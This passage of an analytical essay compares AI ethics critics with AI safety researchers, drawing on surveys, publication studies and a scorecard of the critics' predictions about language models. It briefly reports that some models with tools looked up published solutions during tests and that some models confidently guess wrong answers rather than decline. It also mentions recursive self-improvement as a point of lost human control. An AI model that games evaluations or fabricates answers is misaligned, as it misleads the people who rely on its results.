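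Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The term refers to safety researchers' thesis about self-preservation. Respondents who were familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

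Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read more about safety. Participants each read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. That counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only lack information, though one short text can't provide much.

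The tool cluster is not the same as the AI ethics critics. None of the nine statements is about present harms or corporate power, and people with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents from industry agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. An engineer who wants AGI as fast as possible and trusts the off switch would fit the cluster, but the critics complain about people like that. One respondent wrote, as a critic might, that the pressing risk was evil corporations and not evil AI, but the survey can't show how many others thought so.

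### Larger surveys

Several larger surveys asked researchers about both present harms and extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those asked, 86 percent thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71 percent thought the same about inequality. Across the whole survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues don't report how the two sets of answers were related, but the percentages imply that at least about a quarter of researchers combined serious concern about false information with a 10 percent or higher chance of such outcomes.

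O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks very different in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, and only about 3 percent named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks. But only 4.5 percent named bias and just over 1 percent named environmental damage, so by the same reasoning their figures would be a corrective to the critics too.

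In their survey, 10 percent of researchers who doubted that AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of those who thought it inevitable. This is what one would expect if the critics' views come as a package. The answers about privacy don't fit that pattern, because one would expect doubters to be more concerned about a present harm, but they named privacy less often (2 percent, compared with 5). Both differences are weak evidence, since each person could name only one worry and about nine in ten doubters named something other than hype.

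In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) came closer to the right design. They asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from bias to the collapse of civilisation, and calculated which ratings were positively correlated. Voters who thought catastrophes likely also tended to think a financial meltdown likely. Experts' likelihood ratings for different kinds of risk were less closely related. Neither pattern looks like two camps with opposite fears. However, some people rate every risk highly, which can hide a negative correlation between two concerns, and the researchers defined their clusters by positive correlations only. Also, only 120 of the 8,000 experts invited agreed to take part.

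For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. The five rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. The list includes concerns from both camps, but it averages the experts' ratings, so half the panel might have cared only about weapons and the other half only about power. Anyone could check this with the public data, preferably from the first round, because the experts later saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

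*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is an older survey that covers more of the views at issue. It polled specialists in language processing on industry influence, AGI, ethics and whether language models understand language. Respondents split almost exactly in half over the importance of AGI, and again over whether models understand language. The same two groups could have disagreed on both questions, or the two splits could be unrelated. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and many people may have changed their minds since.

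### Who writes with whom

Publication records cover far more people than surveys do, but they show behaviour, not belief. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. After using a language model to remove irrelevant papers, they labelled the rest by keywords and the authors by their papers. They then measured homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within one field.

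In a hypothetical network of three safety authors and three ethics authors, a link joins any two who have written a paper together. All three safety authors are linked to one another, two links join ethics authors, and one link joins the two fields. Homophily, the share of links that stay within a field, is therefore 5/6, or 83 percent. If the six had chosen their co-authors at random, the expected share would be 40 percent, because six of the 15 possible pairs are in the same field.

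The real figure was 83.1 percent, among 4,564 authors with at least two papers, which was higher than chance would explain. Oddly, it was also higher than the separate figures for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent). The likely reason is that 51 percent of these authors were "mixed", with keywords from both fields, and the calculation either left them out or treated them as a third group. The keywords are also broad. Those for safety include "jailbreaking" and "testing" as well as "existential risk", so a safety author may work on protecting chatbots from hackers and have thought little about extinction.

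According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the figures in the results table are for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths from safety authors to ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and they would do so regardless of how the two fields regarded each other.

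The ethics authors are not a close-knit group either. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five co-author steps, compared with 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. With random labels, the expected figure for these mixed pairs is 21.5 percent.

### Who mentions whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, or how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, or how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Scores of 3 and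 4 counted as high, which gives four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |

Most of the confrontation comes from the ethics conferences, which published 26 of the 32 papers, including the one by Raji and colleagues on AI that doesn't work. These 26 are still only about 1.5 percent of the ethics papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never mention AI ethics.

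Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had at first placed in the three rare categories and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged majority. Their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but those scores were no longer independent of the model's.

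The sample of 100 is also too small to rule out many missed confrontational papers. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, up to 3 percent of the disengaged papers, or about 100, could still be in the wrong category. That would be three times the number classed as confrontational, though disengagement would still be by far the largest category.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but low scores can't show motive. A paper on how well a program recognises darker skin has no particular reason to discuss extinction, whether its author fears superintelligence or thinks the idea absurd. The published research therefore shows two fields that mostly work separately and don't discuss each other. Open hostility is much easier to find in essays, podcasts and social media posts, which neither publication study covers.

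### Asking the critics themselves

A proper test would need a survey that includes many critics. Lists of authors from machine learning conferences will miss most sociologists, lawyers and campaigners. Pew Research Center used a better method for its survey of American AI experts, drawing names from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including some on policy, social science, identity and ethics. Even this method would leave out unions and civil rights groups, whose priorities often differ from those of academic critics.

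The survey should ask about each of the five beliefs separately, and should separate the distraction claim from the hype claim. It should also ask respondents to divide a fixed budget between present harms and extinction, because they could otherwise rate both as important. With 300 respondents, it could measure a correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.1.

The researchers would then have to check correlations within each field as well as across the whole sample. If ethics researchers doubt AGI more than safety researchers do, and also blame corporations more, the two beliefs will be correlated overall even if they are unrelated among ethics researchers. In that case the package of beliefs would describe an average difference between fields, and knowing that a particular fairness researcher distrusts Google would not help predict what she thinks of language models. Matching each person's answers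 to their publications would also show what the majority who never mention the other field believe about it.

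## How fairness researchers, critical scholars, unions and civil rights groups differ

Published work can't replace the missing survey, but it shows which of the five beliefs that work depends on. Fairness and audit researchers measure systems and try to repair them. When Obermeyer and colleagues found that a hospital program ranked patients by cost instead of illness, they trained new versions that predicted illness. Critical scholars more often ask whether anyone should build or buy such a system. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) calls AI a "major societal problem" whether or not it works.

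Unions bargain over what employers may do with software. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and requires studios to disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. The two sides could agree to these terms without deciding whether AI understands a script. Some activists use stronger language. An essay in the magazine Waging Nonviolence (2026) describes AI as a weapon that corporations and their government allies use "to wage class war".

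Civil rights groups go to court. The ACLU represented Robert Williams, and in 2024 Detroit settled his case by agreeing that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone. That rule protects people both from an inaccurate program and from officers who trust a fairly accurate one too much.

| Group | Present harms come first | Corporate power is the root problem | AGI is neither near nor coherent | Language models lack understanding and aims | Extinction warnings distract or advertise |
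|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and audit researchers | Yes (Raji and colleagues) | Partly: a badly chosen target caused the bias (Obermeyer and colleagues) | A poor research goal, but perhaps possible (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | Divided: AI agents are "goal-directed" (Mitchell and colleagues) | Fears of misdirected AI are premature (Raji and colleagues) |
| Critical scholars | Yes (Bender and Hanna) | Yes (Watters) | Yes (Bender) | Yes (Bender) | Yes (Bender and Hanna) |
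| Unions and their allies | Acts on them without ranking them (writers' contract) | Yes (Waging Nonviolence) | Not at issue (writers' contract) | Not at issue (writers' contract) | Suspects promises of benefit (Waging Nonviolence) |
| Civil rights groups | Acts on them without ranking them (Detroit settlement) | Police misuse is the target (Detroit settlement) | Not at issue (Detroit settlement) | Not at issue (Detroit settlement) | Not at issue (Detroit settlement) |

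Only the critical scholars hold the full set of views. "Not at issue" means only that union officers and ACLU lawyers could win these agreements whatever they believed about AGI. Each row is based on a few texts, and people within a group disagree. Margaret Mitchell, for example, co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and now warns about goal-directed agents.

Unions have a reason to take AI's abilities seriously, because employers may cut jobs that software can do. But employers may also cut jobs because they wrongly believe that software can do them. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. They also cite a study in which shares fell over the following months at 56 percent of companies that announced staff cuts. Share prices are a poor measure of whether the software worked, and some employers probably blamed AI for cuts they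 wanted anyway. Workers lost their jobs whether or not the software could do them, so a union can oppose the cuts without taking a side on capability.

### Whether it matters if AI works

Bender and Hanna still treat most claims about AI's abilities as hype. In February 2026 their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, applied that label to Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. A month earlier, in an issue titled *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender accused AI's boosters of trying to erase the work of people who resist AI.

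An essay in The Philosophical Salon also makes the charge of denialism. It grants that denying that language models work may have made some sense two years ago, but calls the position untenable now and names Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* as its most systematic statement. This is only partly fair to them, because they also object to surveillance and wage theft, which working software can assist.

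*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) criticizes the AI industry but says it is "no longer tenable" to call AI all smoke and mirrors. It compares the present with the enclosure movement, in which English landowners took common land into private hands. The comparison works only if AI tools are valuable, because landowners had little reason to enclose worthless land.

Ray and Guest think both sides of this quarrel have misdiagnosed the problem. They object to using "stochastic parrot" merely to counter hype, and to revising the criticism whenever models improve. They ask instead what people lose when they hand over the work of thinking, and who is harmed, especially in work that mostly women do. For example, a student whose chatbot writes an excellent essay has still not practised writing one. A better chatbot may do more harm, because the student has less reason to step in.

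The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly argues that the industry's path would disenfranchise much of the public even if the technology worked well, and adds that "it often doesn't". A teacher who wants students to learn to write can set aside how capable the technology is, but capability matters for estimating how many translators will lose their jobs or whether an agent could break into a power company's network.

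### Protest against a single "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix accept most of the critics' worldview but think many protesters unintentionally help the industry. They argue that the word "AI" refers to no fixed set of things, and that there is no agreed test for what qualifies and no common nature behind the word. They combine this point with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press exaggerates an incident, authorities condemn a marginal group as a threat to society, and new controls remain after the panic. With AI, they say, the companies themselves spread the alarm, and the supposed threat is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product. In their view, people who protest against "AI" as a single powerful thing make that imaginary product look more real.

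Their best example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia told an interviewer that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs that help most with climate modelling or new materials are mostly small and predictive, while large language models drive the construction of data centres. Calling both "AI" lets people use the benefits of the small programs to excuse the pollution from the large ones.

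The claim that protest strengthens the industry has much less support. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves list San Francisco, New York state and Thailand among the places that have halted data centre construction while dealing with public opposition and strain on local resources. A halt delays the industry's projects and costs it money. A vague slogan may do no harm if the campaign makes a specific demand, such as no gas turbines beside a particular neighbourhood.

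They also go too far when they conclude that policy to govern "AI" must fail if the word does not refer to a single kind of thing. Legislators regulate "vehicles" although bicycles and lorries have little in common. Luccioni and LaCroix even credit the European Union's AI Act, which covers many kinds of system, with leading OpenAI and Anthropic to watermark their models' output.

### Refusal and repair

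Luccioni and LaCroix mostly propose repairs. They want people to name the particular tool they are discussing and developers to disclose how much energy and labour it requires. A hospital choosing software to look for breast cancer in scans could then compare a large model with a small program that does the same job on far less electricity.

Watters says advocates of computing have insisted for a century that everyone must surrender to the inevitable. She thinks they are wrong, and wants people to remember that they can say no. From this position, fixing a flawed system can look like a trap. After *Gender Shades*, companies made their programs more accurate for darker-skinned women. An auditor would count that as a success, but someone who opposes all police face searches may see only a better surveillance tool. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) introduces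 a paper that warns of such "decoys" in the pursuit of accountability. The paper distinguishes the technical systems from the "political-economic project" that sustains them, so fixing a system may leave the project untouched.

Refusing to use AI is hard for one person acting alone. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* predicts that, under real economic pressure, only people with an "extreme ideological commitment" will abstain. Yet Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85 percent of the visual artists polled refused to use generative AI at all. Artists who feel strongly may have been more likely to answer, but the figure still suggests that abstaining isn't confined to a few people with extreme views. The Hollywood contract shows how a union can make refusal easier, since it lets writers decline to use a chatbot and keep their jobs.

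In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Gebru says that critics need to build different things with different resources. She had mixed feelings about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models needed less computing power than their American rivals. She thought the company showed that constraints encourage invention, but it had still built a large language model. She would prefer many small local efforts, each making a tool for a specific purpose. Her proposal answers the charge that the critics oppose all technology, though small tools would have to compete for users with one general model that does many jobs fairly well.

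### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share some of the critics' conclusions but expect far more from the technology. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform economies over decades. Researchers first develop a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. A better model shortens only the early stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although much better equipment exists.

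Narayanan and Kapoor say in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because the thesis is about how society absorbs AI. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried them on any given day. This is good evidence that access doesn't guarantee use. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because an attacker needs only one capable model and one badly defended target, without the staff retraining that a hospital needs before software can improve care.

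They accept the critics' five beliefs to different degrees:

- **Present harms.** They worry about them, but they also want societies to become resilient to catastrophes.
- **Corporate power.** They expect AI to increase inequality, as earlier technologies did in capitalist societies, without making companies the source of every problem.
- **AGI.** They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", yet they plan for AI far more advanced than today's.
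- **Understanding and aims.** They reject the picture of AI as humanlike. Their case for safety depends instead on limiting what systems can do, which they think is possible without giving those systems the right goals.
- **Extinction warnings.** They think that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire, but they credit their opponents with good faith.

Their case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or pollution, according to a legal scholar's review in Jotwell. A critic can therefore use their argument against emergency controls on superintelligence and still demand strict rules for products already on the market.

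Watters objects to the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor called much of AI "snake oil" in a 2024 book, and she asks what changed. She takes the new label to imply that technology always moves towards progress, and counters with the historian David Noble's argument that engineers serve the companies and armies that pay them. She admits her reading is ungenerous, and she overlooks that Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But they also write that AI "is not going away", which people who want to refuse it can't accept.

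*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay from the opposite direction, attributing its popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A better test is whether two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions hold. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that extra computation helps much less with forecasting than with chess.

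Narayanan now puts more emphasis on the safety researchers' main worry. In 2025 he and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026) made that exception part of the main argument of a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* In September 2026 he wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is the point at which humans can lose control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. He still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the obstacles lie outside the machines.

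### Catastrophe from ordinary harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, "decisive". Her alternative is an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions interact for years and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

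Her illustration, set in 2040, is a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to aim for it. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in shared facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices give attackers a way into larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't coordinate a response because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

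Kasirzadeh can therefore agree with the critics about present harms and corporate power. Her argument doesn't depend on AGI or on whether language models understand anything. But she has to reject the distraction claim, at least as a general rule, because on her account existential risk is a reason to work on manipulation and surveillance now. She also disagrees with safety researchers who treat these problems as less serious, and quotes Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns are not "existentially serious".

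A simple model shows what her hypothesis requires. Suppose a society starts with resilience R₀, loses d points a year to AI's harms and regains r points through repair. After t years it has

R = R₀ − t(d − r).

If it starts at 100, loses 5 a year and regains 3, it has 40 left after 30 years, and a shock it could once have survived could destroy it. If it regains 5 a year, it never weakens. The real processes would be far less regular, but the case depends on damage exceeding repair for a long time. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate, but suggests computer simulations as a next step.

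Past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, but she replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover. In her scenario, the cyberattack, the propaganda and the wars cause most of the damage, while a biased hiring program would add little. She accepts that many social harms have no existential implications, so people who work on discrimination would still need to argue that it is wrong in itself.

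### Who will sign with whom

Narayanan and Kapoor have gone furthest in working with people who expect superintelligence soon. In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published their joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters. The two sides disagreed about how fast AI would change the world, but agreed that AI companies should be more transparent and that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad. However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't belong to the core of the critics' camp, and Bender, Hanna and Gebru have produced nothing comparable.

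The critics who keep their distance give several reasons. Bender and Hanna counted "AI safety" people among the "grifters" Democrats should avoid. Watters says that doomers exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September, after the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. These are reasons for distrust rather than objections to signing a particular text. A statement that named the responsible companies and left decisions to the public might satisfy part of Watters's complaint, but no wording could satisfy someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

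In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose ending the distinction between AI ethics and AI safety by counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, including work on bias, privacy and concentrated power. They want both kinds of researcher in political discussions of safety. This could give fairness researchers access to funding and meetings that now go to others. It would also classify scholars who study how to stop universities from buying chatbots as safety researchers, a label many of them would refuse.

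## How the critics' predictions about language models have turned out

Wrong forecasts about AI's abilities would weaken Bender and Hanna's case more than a union's or a civil rights lawyer's, because Bender and Hanna dismiss extinction warnings partly on the grounds of what language models can't do. Bender complained to KQED that AI is the only technology people are expected to judge by promises about its future. She said nobody excuses a new car's poor mileage on the grounds that a later model will do better. But the critics have also made claims about the future, some of them more than five years ago.

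Scoring a claim requires its exact words, its date and a description of what would make it true. The verdict can be "borne out", "failed", "undecided" or "not a prediction". A claim that no system of a certain kind can do something counts as a prediction because it covers systems that nobody has built yet, but a remark about one existing model does not. Nobody can score a conditional forecast until its condition is met.

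Most of the ten statements below come from Bender and Koller's octopus paper and from the parrot paper. One comes from Bender's November 2024 lecture, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, and one from Hanna's interview with KQED. The clearest claim that progress had stopped comes from a 2025 working paper by the economist Storm, who cites the core critics but isn't one of them. Someone else might pick a different ten, so the number that turned out right or wrong isn't a success rate.

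| Statement | Source | True if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple sum is "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" | Bender and Koller, 2020 | Models trained only to predict text keep failing at simple sums | Failed |
| GPT-2 can't advise on a bear attack because it "does not know the meaning" | Bender and Koller, 2020 | (describes one model) | Not a prediction |
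| "LMs producing text will reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Tests find prejudices from the training text in the output | Borne out |
| Synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Machine-written text spreads and nobody answers for it | Borne out |
| Imputing meaning to such text "can mislead both NLP researchers and the general public" | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Many people treat chatbots as minds | Borne out |
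| The growth of models "can be expected to continue" while it improves performance | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Developers keep scaling up, and energy use rises | Borne out |
| A model's text "can't have been" grounded in any model of the world | Bender and colleagues, 2021 | No such system builds and uses an internal model of what its data describe | Failed |
| When a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" | The Student Life, 2024 | Models do no better than guessing | Failed |
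| The industry has reached "peak GenAI" | Storm, 2025 | Later models are hardly better | Failed |
| The AI boom is "very bubble shaped" | KQED, 2025 | Prices collapse because AI can't earn back what companies spent on it | Undecided |

### Warnings that came true

The critics' warnings of harm have held up well, and one of them was a bolder prediction than it now seems. In an October 2024 interview, which Bender and colleagues published the next year, Bender recalled that in late 2020 people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems. For example, a speech recogniser would propose several possible transcripts and the language model would rank them. OpenAI had begun to generate text with its models, but Bender said she and her co-writers felt "on thin ice" giving that use so much emphasis. They still named automatically written term papers and social media bots as likely problems,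 more than a year and a half before ChatGPT.

Bender's *Media* lists press coverage that shows how these problems developed. It includes a March 2024 Bloomberg article about tests that found racial bias in OpenAI's GPT when it was used as a recruitment tool, and a March 2026 report that Wikipedia had banned AI-generated text from its articles. In November 2025, *New York Magazine* reported that many users feel they are talking to a real person. These articles support the forecasts that models would reproduce bias and that people would imagine minds behind the text. They don't show that models amplify bias, because showing that would require comparing the models' output with their training text.

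Bender and colleagues didn't say how often harm would occur, so any noticeable amount was enough for their forecasts to come true. They were also partly wrong about how the harm would happen. They worried about readers who didn't know a machine had written a text, but Bender told KQED they hadn't realised people would happily read synthetic text while knowing what it was, which she finds "very surprising".

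The critics underestimated one danger. They imagined users asking a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as how to avoid tax, and assumed that these users would know the answers weren't credible and would treat them only as clues to what was in the training data. The danger is much greater if the answers are reliable, which is why safety researchers worry about models giving out recipes for weapons.

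Bender and colleagues expected language models to keep growing for as long as growth improved performance. They based this forecast on a finding, cited in their paper, that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every four months. Companies have kept building larger models, and data centres' electricity use has risen too.

The critics also warn that power is concentrating in a few rich firms, but their early papers contain no clear forecast of it. The parrot paper only reports an earlier recommendation, by Strubell and colleagues, that governments pay for computing power so that more researchers have access. In 2023 Weil described the industry as controlled by a handful of companies, and that description still fits. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future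 spending, as The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. But smaller companies release capable models that anyone can download, so control over the use of AI is less concentrated than the spending.

### Three plus five

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 in place of the octopus. They gave it the start of a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, asks a survivalist what to do, and they printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, the survivalist replied only with the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 didn't know what the words meant. Their wording limited this conclusion to GPT-2, but the octopus story implies that later models would fail too, and they don't.

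Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do sums like three plus five, because the words have to be interpreted in terms of numbers, which lie outside language. As evidence, they reported that GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number at all. Their prediction had failed by the time they presented the paper at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy when the prompt included some worked examples. If GPT-2's wrong answers were evidence for their argument, GPT-3's right answers have to count as evidence against it, though a defender can still say that GPT-3 shuffled digits without knowing what a number is.

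The same paper contains a more careful test, which involves programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without seeing any translated sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs ever matched the ones that learn from translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. But they added that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so a pass wouldn't have settled the matter. Today's models translate very well, but they haven't passed this test as it was set, because their training text contains plenty of translations.

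### Right answers and proofs

In her 2024 lecture, Bender compared a chatbot to a Magic 8 Ball and said that connecting it to good sources wouldn't help, since "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Examinations can test this claim about ability. Phan and colleagues' January 2025 paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a test of the same name, made up of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives a score of 74.2 percent for Fable.

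Someone guessing on 100 yes-or-no questions would get 74 or more right less than once in a million attempts, and most questions in this exam are far harder to guess because they require an exact answer. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Fable could use tools, and Kouremetis found that some models with tools looked up published solutions in other tests.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and there was no earlier proof to look up. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof isn't evidence that Claude could have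 found it alone.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second,

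determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

The formulas look almost the same, but we can calculate the determinant quickly for larger grids. The new result proves that we can't do this for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

In September 2023 Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to learn things that aren't in its training data, since "otherwise you're expecting magic". The axioms and methods behind these proofs were in the data, so a defender could say that the proofs are consistent with her claim. But human mathematicians also start from what they have read, and if her claim is compatible with a model working out new theorems from old ones, it sets hardly any limit on what a model can do.

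The same results count against Storm's claim of "peak GenAI". Many people had similar doubts in August 2025, after GPT-5's disappointing debut, and *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Storm went further and argued that returns were diminishing rapidly and that more data centres and chips would bring current models no closer to AGI. Nobody can judge the claim about AGI without a definition of the term. Storm could reply that much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning and tools, not size alone, but models still got much better after the supposed peak.

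### Guessing

The critics' complaints about reliability have lasted better. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer).

A model that always admits when it doesn't know would score zero. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

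These figures leave out every question a model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra isn't wrong 59 percent of the time. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and answers 59 percent of the other ten wrongly, while a second answers 50 correctly and 11 percent of the other fifty wrongly. Each gives about six wrong answers. In a 2026 paper, Storm says leading models invent answers to roughly 3 to 8 percent of general factual questions. That is far lower than 59 percent mainly because it is a share of all questions.

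A confident guess is still worse than a refusal for someone who can't check the answer. Bender is right that a model's fluent tone is no sign that its answer is correct. But frequent guessing, like cheating, varies widely between different companies' models, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

### A forecast, a description or an argument

In the 2024 interview Bender said that "stochastic parrot" is "just a description" of a language model. Read as a description, the passage is about the systems of early 2021, and it could be accurate for them even if later systems are different. Piper takes roughly this view in The Argument, writing that the phrase described base models, not today's chatbots.

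The words "can't have been" make the passage an argument about every system trained on text alone, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict a character, word or string from its context. The Othello network fits that definition, and it built and used a record of the board. A critic can answer that a board isn't the world, and Vafa and colleagues' work on orbits shows that a model can predict something well while representing it poorly. How well chatbots represent the real world is therefore still an open question, but the argument that their training prevents them from representing it at all has failed.

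The paper's most useful forecast of ability comes earlier, where Bender and colleagues wrote that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". The proofs don't refute this. A proof checker accepts or rejects strings of symbols without regard to their meaning, so producing a computer-checked proof is almost purely a matter of manipulating form. But if proving the Riemann hypothesis is a task of that kind, the claim rules out very little. Computer code and fraudulent emails are also form, so a system that could only manipulate form might still break into a power company's network.

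The passage may also follow from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning in terms of what speakers intend. If so, no exam result could refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect language models to do badly on exams. Critics who defend the passage this way therefore can't use it to argue that models won't acquire dangerous abilities.

### Whether the products are of any use

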